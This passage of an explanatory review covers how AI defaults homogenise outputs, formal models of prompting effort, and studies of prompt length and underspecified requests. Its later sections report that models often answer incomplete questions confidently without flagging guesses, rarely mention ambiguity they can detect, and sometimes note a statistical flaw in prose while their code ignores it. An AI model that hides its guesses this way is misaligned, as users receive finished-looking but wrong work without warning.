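When people accept the default or correct it only partly, their results move towards the average. In the example above, the user at 1.5 gives the AI enough information to cut the weight on the default to 0.29, so the output averages about 1.07. Everyone in the default group gets the same output. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that the variety shrinks further as communication takes more effort. They call this *homogenisation*. If people can also work alone, some of the variety returns when communication takes a lot of effort, because the users with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI.

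In this account, the AI knows the population perfectly and each user makes the best choice available. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment that fits the prediction, in which Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. However, the experiment does not show that saving effort caused the similarity.

The mathematical model probably exaggerates the effect, since it gives the same answer to everyone who specifies nothing, whereas real systems usually vary their answers. Castro and colleagues expect this variation to reduce homogenisation but not remove it. Random variety would not help the individual user much, though. The editor would still get a picture in which a tablecloth hides the table, even if it differed from her competitors' pictures.

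The position of the default also matters. Suppose an AI leans slightly to the right on politics. Left-leaning journalists have to say more to get the article they want, while the articles of those who accept the default carry its full leaning. Castro and colleagues find that a small leaning barely changes the average user's loss, because it helps nearly as many people as it hurts. A small leaning could therefore influence a lot of writing without making users noticeably less satisfied.

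They also examine an AI whose training under-represents unusual tastes. This barely helps people with common tastes, most of whom would have accepted the default anyway, and it makes people with unusual tastes work harder. When everyone uses the AI, slightly over-representing unusual tastes in training can be better for the population as a whole.

Homogenisation could build up if each AI is trained on the outputs of the last. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI and no preference lies beyond a certain distance from the average, all outputs eventually become identical. If preferences follow a bell curve, which has no such limit, outputs cannot become identical in a finite number of training rounds. Castro and colleagues believe that variety would still vanish in the long run but have not proved it. When people can opt out, some variety always survives, because those who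 work without the AI keep adding unusual examples to the training data.

In one simulation by Castro and colleagues, human-made work from the most unusual 1% of the population kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 1 for preferences. Work from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05. The basic spiral rests on the strong assumption that each AI learns only from the previous round's outputs. Castro and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that models avoid collapse when developers add AI-made data to the original human data instead of replacing it.

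### Does a better model call for more effort or less?

Castro and colleagues assume an AI that is already perfect, so they cannot say what happens to prompts as models improve. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, offer a simpler framework that includes the ability of the model. They use θ for the model's capacity to turn prompts into good outputs, *s* for the user's skill at prompting and *x* for the effort spent on writing and refining prompts. The quality of the output is

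$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}.$$

Quality starts at 0, rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1, which stands for a perfect result. Each unit of effort costs *k*, so the user wants to maximise *Q* − *kx*. It pays to continue until a little more effort adds only as much quality as it costs. The gain from a little more effort is the derivative of *Q*, so the stopping point satisfies

$$\theta s\, e^{-\theta s x} = k, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x^* = \frac{\ln(\theta s/k)}{\theta s}.$$

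At this point the quality is 1 − *k*/(θ*s*). If θ*s* is no greater than *k*, prompting isn't worth the effort. The table shows the best amount of effort when *k* is 0.05.

| θ*s* | Best effort *x** | Quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.136 | 7.4 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

As the model improves, the best amount of effort rises at first and then falls. A better model makes each unit of effort more productive, which favors more effort, but it also brings the user close to maximum quality sooner, which leaves less to gain. Setting the derivative of *x** to zero puts the peak at θ*s* = *ke*, where *e* is about 2.718. Quality at the peak is always 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, whatever the cost of effort. Users who would settle for lower quality should put in more effort when the model improves, and users who already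 get higher quality should put in less.

The peak is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the study. Jahani and colleagues write only that the best effort "may change" as capacity increases. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), states in its main text that effort rises with capacity, which is true only up to the peak. The appendix of that version supports the inference. It splits the gain from a better model into a "model effect", with effort held fixed, and a "prompting effect", from the change in effort:

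$$\text{prompting effect} = \frac{k}{\theta^2 s}\left[1 - \ln\frac{\theta s}{k}\right].$$

This is positive below θ*s* = *ke* and negative above it.

A negative prompting effect can result from a sensible choice by the user. Suppose an upgrade raises θ*s* from 0.5 to 1. With the old effort of 4.6, quality would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. The user instead cuts effort to 3.0 and gets 0.95, so the model effect is +0.09 and the prompting effect is −0.04. The user is better off with less effort, because quality minus cost is 0.80 instead of the 0.76 it would be at the old effort.

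Jahani and colleagues assume that *k* is close to zero, since revising a prompt usually takes little effort. This puts the peak very early, at a θ*s* of about 0.027 if *k* is 0.01, for example. Almost any usable model would be past that point, so users should put in less effort with each upgrade. In their experiments, however, people with the stronger of two image models wrote longer prompts. Length is an imperfect measure of effort, but the result is a reason not to treat the formula as a forecast.

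Whether the best effort rises or falls with capacity also depends on the shape of the quality function. For open-ended tasks with no perfect result, such as designing a logo, the 2025 version replaces the formula with *Q* = ln(1 + (θ + *s*)*x*). The best effort is then 1/*k* − 1/(θ + *s*), which always rises with capacity. With *k* at 0.05, it goes from 18 to 19 when θ + *s* doubles from 0.5 to 1. Jahani and colleagues describe both formulas as illustrative. Effort may plausibly fall, therefore, when a task has a clear target that models can nearly reach, but not necessarily for other kinds of task.

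The first formula also suggests that better models narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users. When θ is 0.5 and *k* is 0.05, a user with a skill of 0.2 gets a quality of 0.50 and a user with a skill of 1 gets 0.90. When θ is 1, the same users get 0.75 and 0.95. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20 because the skilled user had less room to improve.

Users who intend to reuse a prompt have more reason to work on it. If the furniture company applies the same prompt to 400 products, it can spread the work of writing it over 400 pictures, which is equivalent to dividing *k* by 400. With θ*s* at 0.5, the best effort rises from 4.6 to 16.6. This is only about 3.6 times as much work for 400 times the use, because further effort adds less and less.

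### What the calculations leave out

The two frameworks differ on what happens when a user writes almost nothing. Jahani and colleagues assume that zero effort gives zero quality however good the model is, while Castro and colleagues assume that it gives the model's default output, which may be exactly what the user wants. The second assumption is closer to how people use current systems, where a few words often produce something usable, so the first framework probably overstates the value of effort for users with ordinary tastes.

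Castro and colleagues assume that users know the AI's defaults and can predict how close a given amount of effort will bring the result to what they want, which they acknowledge is more realistic for experienced users. The gulf of envisioning is largely the inability to make such predictions. An editor who doesn't expect the tablecloth can't decide whether it is worth ruling out, and may write too little about the table and too much about the light. Jahani and colleagues likewise assume that users choose the best level of effort, which requires knowing how much the next revision will help.

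In both frameworks, all the effort comes from the user. Neither allows the AI to ask a question, although the answer to one well-chosen question might supply a missing bit of information with less effort than writing another paragraph of instructions. They also don't separately count the effort of reading and checking the results. This matters little for a picture, but checking a long report or a program may take more time than writing the prompt. In the formula for *Q*, more effort is always better, so it cannot describe a prompt whose extra instructions conflict or distract the model.

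The largest omission is the user who doesn't yet know what they want. Castro and colleagues deliberately restrict their analysis to people who could do the task themselves and whose preferences stay fixed. Jahani and colleagues measure quality on a scale that doesn't change as the user works. The editor's headline strip fits neither assumption. She didn't know she wanted it until she saw a picture without one, so more effort would not have put it into her prompt. Her first short prompt produced a picture she couldn't use. Both frameworks would count that only as a loss of quality, but she learned from it what to ask for next.

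## Do people write longer prompts, and what leads them to?

The editor made her second prompt longer because the first picture had a cloth on the table. People also write longer prompts for other reasons. She might have switched to a better model and found that it could follow instructions about the light. She might have read a list of tips for image prompts, or moved on from a single picture to a whole catalogue page. Records of ordinary use mix these causes, so a rise in average length is weak evidence for any one of them, but experiments can hold some of them fixed.

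### Writing for a more capable model

Jahani and colleagues ran two experiments, and within each experiment they varied only the model. In December 2023, they asked people recruited online to copy a picture as closely as possible by prompting an image model. In the summer of 2025, they asked other people to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Each participant got one of 15 pictures or one of 15 briefs at random. The analysis covers 1,893 people who copied a picture and 1,857 who designed a logo.

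The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems, and participants did not know which one they had. The first group used DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, and the second used its successor, DALL-E 3. The third also used DALL-E 3, but the language model GPT-4 rewrote every prompt, hidden from the participant, before the image model received it. OpenAI supplied DALL-E 3 to developers with this rewriting by default. For the second group, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged, which prevented much but not all of the rewriting.

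Participants had up to 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture scored in the top 20%. The models did not retain earlier prompts, so a participant who wanted a warmer version of the last picture had to describe the whole picture again.

People using DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts than people using DALL-E 2, by 24% when copying a picture and 24.7% when designing a logo. In the copying task, the difference grew over successive attempts. The extra words were probably not padding, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the prompts in both groups. People using DALL-E 3 also kept more of their previous prompt when they revised it.

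People seem to have added detail when they saw the model use it. Harder tasks or advice about a particular model cannot explain the difference in prompt length, because the tasks were the same and participants did not know which model they had. A greater need for corrections is also an unlikely explanation, because the people with DALL-E 2 got worse pictures and so had more to correct, yet they wrote less.

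### Did the extra words help?

Jahani and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts by running the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and vice versa.

In the copying task, the researchers scored each picture by its similarity to the target, using a neural network that represents images as vectors. They generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the influence of luck. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, a fairly small gain of 0.19 standard deviations. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts unchanged on DALL-E 3, the scores rose by 0.0084. The prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 scored another 0.0079 higher. About half the gain therefore came from the model and half from what people wrote. On DALL-E 2, however, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than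 the others, so the added detail helped only when the model could use it.

Because logos have no correct answer to compare with, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 nano pick the better of two logos in nearly 21 million comparisons, and scored each logo by its wins and losses. They also asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, but the judges disagreed so often that the scores based on their choices were unstable. On the automated scores, DALL-E 3 produced much better logos than DALL-E 2, but the prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

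| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompt length with DALL-E 3 | 24% | 24.7% |
| Gain over DALL-E 2, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the gain from the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share of the gain from the prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of hidden rewriting | Removed 58% of the gain | No clear effect |

The contrast makes sense because a prompt has to supply much more detail in the copying task. Someone copying a photograph of a building has to specify the number of windows, which the model can't infer. A brewery logo can combine a pine tree, hops and barley in many acceptable ways, so another sentence of description rules out few bad results. The editor's catalogue picture falls between the two.

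Replaying a prompt tests everything that changed in it at once, so the experiments can't show that length caused the gain. People may also have chosen better words or put them in a better order. The shares in the table describe a single upgrade, between two versions of DALL-E that newer image models have since replaced. A current model might get more out of a short prompt than either version did, or make better use of a long one.

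### Longer prompts than the formula predicts

For the copying task, the researchers' own effort formula seems to predict instead that people put in less effort as the model improves.

One explanation is that length is a poor measure of effort. Everyone had to submit ten prompts, which fixed much of the work in advance, and someone who kept most of the last prompt and added a phrase may have worked less than someone who started again. The bonus may also have mattered. It rewarded people for beating others, so a small improvement was worth making even when the picture was already close, whereas in the formula such improvements are hardly worth the effort. Finally, participants may have been in the low range of quality where the formula predicts rising effort, but the similarity scores are not on the formula's scale, so we can't tell.

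The longer logo prompts fit the researchers' formula for open-ended tasks, in which effort always rises. But people lengthened their prompts by about the same proportion in both tasks, even though the extra words helped noticeably only in the copying task. They may have learned that the model could use more detail, but not when the detail was worth writing.

### When the system adds the detail

In the copying task, hidden rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), even though it usually added detail that people might otherwise have had to write themselves. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, slightly less than the 0.0084 that the DALL-E 2 group's prompts gained when researchers ran them on DALL-E 3. The rewriting cancelled out roughly as much as people had added by adapting their prompts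 to the better model.

GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target picture, so it could not check its added details against it. If a participant wrote "a brick house with a red door", GPT-4 might add ivy and evening light that the target did not have. The participant saw only the resulting picture and could easily have blamed their own wording. In the logo task, where added details might be welcome, rewriting raised scores by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant.

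Extra length therefore helps mainly when it adds information about what the user wants. Jahani and colleagues tested only one rewriting system, which had no access to the user's goal, so their result doesn't rule out that a rewriter could help if it had more information or showed the user its changes.

### How prompts changed when Midjourney improved

Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, looked for the same kind of adaptation outside the laboratory. Lin followed 500 committed users of Midjourney, an image generator that many people use through a public chat channel where anyone can read the prompts. Each user had submitted at least 50 prompts in each of four successive versions. Lin focused on the release of version 4 in November 2022 because its pictures matched their prompts much more closely than version 3's did.

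Lin compared each user's last 50 prompts before the release of version 4 with their first 50 after it. The average prompt grew by 3.28 words, or about 17%, from 19.59. A third of the increase was words such as "a" and "the", and the other 2.20 words carried content. Users had often written lists of keywords with version 3, such as "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table", but wrote something closer to a sentence with version 4.

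Users wrote "realistic" and "detailed" less often, probably because version 4 made realistic and detailed pictures without them. They wrote more about colours and camera settings, which version 4 handled better. A total word count does not show these changes.

Lin also replayed prompts across the two versions and attributed 73% of the change in the pictures to the prompts, 20% to the model and 7% to the combination. These figures are not directly comparable with the half that Jahani and colleagues found, because Lin had GPT-4o describe the pictures and calculated how much the descriptions changed, which doesn't show whether the pictures got better. The prompts also came from separate projects, whereas both groups in the copying experiment were aiming at the same pictures. Lin matched each old prompt with the most similar new one, perhaps one robot with another, but two people who want different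 robots will write different prompts whatever model they use.

The study has no comparison group, so users may also have changed their prompts because they gained experience or read new advice. Still, the number of content words jumped immediately after the release, which gradual learning would not explain.

### Revising after a disappointing result

Within a single project, users often lengthen their prompts because they see something wrong or missing. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) grouped Midjourney prompts from early 2023 into 107,051 "threads", each containing one user's attempts at one picture. Threads averaged 1.58 prompts, and only 645 contained ten or more. In those long threads, prompts grew longer on average over the first ten attempts, and their sentences became more complex.

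One user first asked for a walking tiger for a logo, then added a white background, then changed the tiger to a running one. The last prompt described a jumping tiger with an open mouth, in gold and black. It's unclear from the log whether the user had wanted gold and black from the start. Users lengthen prompts both to add details they had left out and to add ones they wanted only after seeing the previous picture.

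Some prompts got shorter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues separated the threads that ended with a longer prompt from those that ended with a shorter one, and found that the growing prompts had started short and the shrinking ones long. Both groups moved towards a similar length, and the researchers suggest that there may be a range of good lengths that users approach from either side. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sorting threads by whether their prompts grew tends to put unusually short first prompts in one group and unusually long ones in the other. But the sorting alone would not make both groups end at the same length.

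Midjourney users could ask for a larger version of a picture, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues took such requests as a sign of approval. Prompts for the enlarged pictures averaged 16.67 words, compared with 14.78 for the rest. The gap is small, and many things besides prompt length affect whether someone likes a picture.

Prompts in these threads grew longer, whereas the human pairs in the basket experiment needed fewer words as they went on because they could reuse a name they had agreed on. Midjourney drew each picture from the current prompt alone, so users could not say "the same tiger, but jumping" and had to repeat every detail they wanted to keep in the next prompt. Some of the growth comes from this limit, and that part may not occur with a model that can refer back to earlier messages.

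Lin found similar growth in prompt length in Midjourney sessions of at least 15 prompts, with most of the increase in the first dozen attempts. To estimate how much users gained by reacting to results, Lin simulated people who had to choose all their prompts before seeing any pictures. They needed 313% more prompts, or about four times as many, to arrive at the same final one. The estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the simulation covered only landscapes and a small set of possible prompts for each session. Still, it may help explain why people prefer to start with a rough prompt and correct it.

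Conversations with chatbots also involve a lot of revision. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers and refined the work instead of accepting the first reply. This figure covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who got what they wanted at once or gave up.

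About one conversation in eight produced a document, a piece of code, an app or something similar. In these conversations, users were more likely than in the others to state their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4). People seem to specify more when they need a finished product. The comparison doesn't show that the product caused the difference, since people who ask for apps may be more experienced or doing harder work.

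In the same conversations, users were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have tested the app or read the document outside the conversation. But if a polished result makes people less likely to notice what is missing, they will also have less reason to revise the prompt.

### Words that people copy from each other

Part of the growth in the length of Midjourney prompts had little to do with the content of the picture. Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified 175 "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that were common in prompts but not in ordinary English. They attribute their popularity to an online community whose members claimed these words made pictures more attractive. Magic words took up a growing share of the prompt as long threads went on, even after accounting for the increase in prompt length. Users also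 repeated words more often, and their writing became easier for a language model to predict.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that users were both adding details they had left out and learning to write in a way that suited the model. They do not estimate how much each contributed. The magic words may well have worked, because they made up 10.9% of the words in prompts for approved pictures and 9.6% in prompts for the rest. But experienced users may have known more of these words and been better at getting good pictures for other reasons, which could also explain the difference.

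Users kept extensive records of this advice. Lin describes websites showing how each artistic style looks in each version of Midjourney, and a public spreadsheet of the artists whose names each version recognises. Such advice goes out of date when the model changes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected their prompts, version 4 was already the default and produced detailed pictures without the phrase "highly detailed", but the phrase was still common. The users Lin studied wrote such words less often than before, but some continued.

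Participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiments received no instructions on how to prompt, and those with the better model still wrote more, so prompts can get longer without advice. Advice probably has more influence on which words people add, especially when they can't easily test whether a word makes a difference.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also see a risk in training new models on approved pictures and their prompts. These prompts partly reflect what the old model responded to, so training on them could make the next model respond even better to magic words and give users more reason to write them.

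### What token counts leave out

The largest reported increase in prompt length comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that the average request grew from about 1,500 prompt tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. A token is a word or part of a word, and 6,000 tokens are roughly 4,500 English words, which would take most people well over an hour to type.

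Users type very few of the tokens counted as prompt tokens, which include everything the model receives, such as program files, documents, transcripts and earlier messages. Someone who writes "shorter, please" at the end of a long conversation may send several thousand tokens with those two words. When a programmer asks a coding agent to add a search box, the agent may make dozens of requests, each containing files and the results of earlier steps. The token count can therefore rise sharply even when the person types less.

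Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of the requests, so they could not separate what people wrote from what software added. They found that programming caused most of the growth. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 prompt tokens, while requests in other categories stayed short and changed little in length. Programming rose from about 11% of all tokens on the service to more than half during 2025. If programmers make up a larger share of users, the average prompt length goes up even when nobody changes how they write. The increase is good evidence that people use models on larger bodies of material, but very weak evidence about how fully they specify what they want.

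Users' own messages are far shorter. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with language models, the median user message was 13 tokens, or about ten words, and messages stayed at roughly that length throughout a conversation. A median gives less weight to the occasional very long message than OpenRouter's average does, but this could hardly account for the gap between 13 and 6,000 tokens.

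### Do typed prompts get longer over the years?

There appear to be no published figures on how the length of typed prompts, excluding pasted text, has changed over several years. The closest evidence is on sentence length and the wording of requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The average length of users' sentences and the number of messages per conversation both increased by about half. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, English sentences became slightly shorter. These changes in sentence length don't show whether whole prompts became longer or shorter, since a user can write longer sentences but fewer of them.

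The tasks people brought to Copilot changed at the same time. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and broader research from 12.7% to 19.2%. A request for a cover letter takes more explaining than a question about the capital of Peru. The change in tasks is consistent with the idea that people write longer prompts because they attempt harder things, but Hicke and Tomlinson did not test how much of the increase in length it explains.

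Most of the change also came from new users. The researchers followed about 12,000 users and found that message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by only 6% to 10% over each person's time on the service. Those who joined later wrote longer sentences from the start. The most active users wrote more complex messages than others even in their first conversations, so practice explains little of the difference.

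Many people now seem to specify less in their requests. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, a user might write "to English" instead of "translate this to English", or paste in an essay without saying that it needs editing. The drop is partly because the later sample contained more follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier ones, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

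Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the model can infer. Their data can't show that any individual learned this, because many new people started using ChatGPT between the two years. The data also include only conversations that users chose to share publicly. Naming the action is only a small part of a specification. A prompt such as "here are my notes, two paragraphs, for a client who is annoyed with us" names no task but specifies the source material, length and audience. Prompts with pasted material and no instruction also became more common, which is another reason to distinguish a prompt's length from how much the user has specified.

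People with technical experience may be moving in the opposite direction. Šekrst and Karlić found the reverse of their main results in a small preliminary sample of prompts from an online forum where users discuss prompting techniques. They expect such users to write longer, more explicit prompts with formatting rules and worked examples. If both trends are real, an average across all users would hide them.

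The limited change in individuals appears to conflict with the experiments by Jahani and colleagues, in which people adjusted to a better model in less than half an hour. But those participants were paid to make at least ten attempts at one task, while most Midjourney users stopped after one or two. In everyday use, people also fall back on familiar phrasing. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that users kept making new kinds of request to a chatbot but settled within a few sessions on two to four ways of phrasing them. Someone who formed these habits with an older model may never try the extra sentence that a newer one could use.

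## What does a model do with what the user leaves out?

The editor's first prompt did not say whether the table should have a cloth. The model could have asked her, or returned the picture with a note that it had assumed a cloth was acceptable. It did neither, so she learned of its choice only when she saw the picture. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, call these three responses "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware". "Unaware" describes only the model's visible behavior. A model that gives no sign of noticing a gap may still be able to point it out if asked.

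If a model states its assumptions instead of asking about them, the user gets a result without having to answer questions first, and has something specific to correct. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that searches model-written code for choices the programmer never made, such as how the program handles invalid input or whether it saves its data, and lists them for the programmer.

When a model guesses what the user left out and proceeds without comment, it saves the most time if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the user has to notice the error unaided, and the output looks just as finished as a correct one.

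### Guesses that read like answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether a model's wording reveals that it is guessing. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions of each question.

The models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, in about 34% of cases. In another 4%, they named the person or thing they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing. In the remaining 62%, they answered as if the question were complete.

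When the models did answer, their error rate was 39.1% on the complete questions and 52.0% on the incomplete ones. They used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete ones. That difference could easily be chance, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording which mistakes came from a missing detail.

The test conditions probably discouraged caveats, because the researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept step-by-step reasoning to a minimum. Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, so a confident reply was sometimes justified.

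### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

A model may answer without clarification because it fails to detect that information is missing, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations with 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The researchers asked ten models to answer the questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous.

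GPT-4o classified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when its task was to answer them, it asked a clarifying question for only 0.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%.

These figures overstate how well the models could detect ambiguity. GPT-4o also judged 61.9% of the clear questions to be ambiguous, so if it had acted on its judgments, it would have asked for needless clarification on most of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, judging 54.8% of the former and 30.4% of the latter to be ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on only 2.3% of the ambiguous questions. Models seem to have some unused ability to detect ambiguity, though less than the 80% figure suggests.

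Su and Cardie suspect that models rarely ask for clarification because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they did not test this. They also found that models asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable, even when the questions still had several readings.

The models in this study are old, and the newer ones that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification far more often. But the two studies also used different kinds of gap. "This chief" obviously refers to someone the user has not named, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks like a complete question. Users are more likely to leave the second kind of gap by accident, since they would probably notice the first.

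### Well-sourced answers to a different question

A wrong guess matters more when the model bases a lot of work on it. Wen and colleagues studied deep research agents, which search the web and scientific papers over many steps and then write a long report with citations. To see what users leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and the agent DR Tulu. The participants rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the report.

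In 176 pairs of first and last questions, the last question contained information missing from the first. Users added scope, such as a time period or population, in 45% of the pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as a comparison they wanted, in 33%. Some pairs fell into more than one group. Three people are a narrow basis for these percentages. Users may also have come to want some of the additions only while reading the first report.

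The researchers then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from nearly 900 questions in three existing benchmarks. The model deleted preferences and limits on scope, and replaced technical terms such as "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with general ones such as "pain relievers". To check whether the results were realistic, the researchers used the same method on the junior researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to tell the machine-made versions from the real first questions. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

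Three agents answered the original and altered questions. A judge model scored every report against the criteria for the *original* question, so the scores on the altered questions measure how well each agent served a user who had left something out. The table gives the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when all three kinds of information were missing.

| Agent | Score with the full question | Score with details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
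|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores fell by 60% to 65% on this benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. They also fell significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark when only scope was missing, and in seven when only terminology was missing.

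One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the mention of tonsils was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its answer may well have been a good one for the question it received. Such low scores measure the intent gap, and a human researcher given the same question might have done no better without asking for clarification.

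A user who checked the sources would find them no worse than usual. Cited documents supported the claims attached to them about as often as before, at 50.9% compared with 50.5% for DR Tulu and 68.8% compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. The agent had researched something other than what the user wanted, but it had not invented more facts.

The replacement topics may have come from what the agents had learned in training. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word or word fragment in a search came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When details were missing, fewer of the words came from the user and, in most cases, more came from none of these sources, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents were relying on training. Part of this shift is unavoidable because a shorter question has fewer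 words to reuse. But when all the details were missing, the agents also changed direction more often and narrowed their searches less, which fits the researchers' interpretation.

### Does it help to state the assumption?

In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agents showed no awareness of a gap. Agents probably notice the largest gaps most easily, and those are also the hardest to fill correctly, so this result isn't evidence that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The scores cover only the first report, but the main benefit of a stated assumption comes afterwards, when the user reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" and can correct it in one sentence.

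Still, a model can describe a problem accurately and do nothing about it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk. In one setting, child-welfare staff have to decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to come to harm *if nobody steps in*. Past records include both children who received help and children who did not, so a program that learns from all of them can rate a child as low-risk because similar children did well after getting help. One remedy, under certain statistical assumptions, is to use only records of cases that nobody investigated.

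When the prompt did not explain any of this, the five newest models handled the problem correctly in 23% of child-welfare programs, 2% of healthcare programs and 78% of employment programs. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the written explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. One GPT-6 Astra response, for instance, stated that its predictions showed risk under past screening practices, not risk without services.

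That is an honest description, and a fair reading of a prompt that didn't say how staff would use the predictions. But a user who runs the program without reading the note gets the wrong numbers. When the prompt described the intervention and the intended use, nearly all responses from the newest models were correct, even without instructions on the statistical method. The models could solve the problem, but they mostly didn't apply the solution unless the prompt explained the program's purpose.

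### How often do models guess right?

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and they checked the outputs against all of them. They counted an omitted requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs met it.

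By this strict standard, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a short summary (70.7%), and worst on requirements that apply only in some cases, such as a weather warning that matters only for certain trips (22.9%). In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed 25.1% of the requirements.

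Models sometimes became worse at meeting unstated requirements after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left a requirement about as well met as before or improved it, but 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Other wording in the same prompt also affected whether a model met an unstated requirement.

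A developer may not notice such a change for some time. If a fault appears in a share *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing none in *N* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer therefore has to read

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

outputs. Suppose the furniture company also uses a model to write its product descriptions. If a fifth of the products have a warranty and the model leaves out half of the warranties, then *p* is 0.1 and someone has to read 29 descriptions. They would also have to repeat the check after every update, and know to look for warranties in the first place.

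### When every attempt makes the same guess

An easier way to find a gap might be to run the same prompt several times. If a request has two readings, some attempts should follow one and some the other, and the difference would alert the user. Several tools for programmers work this way.

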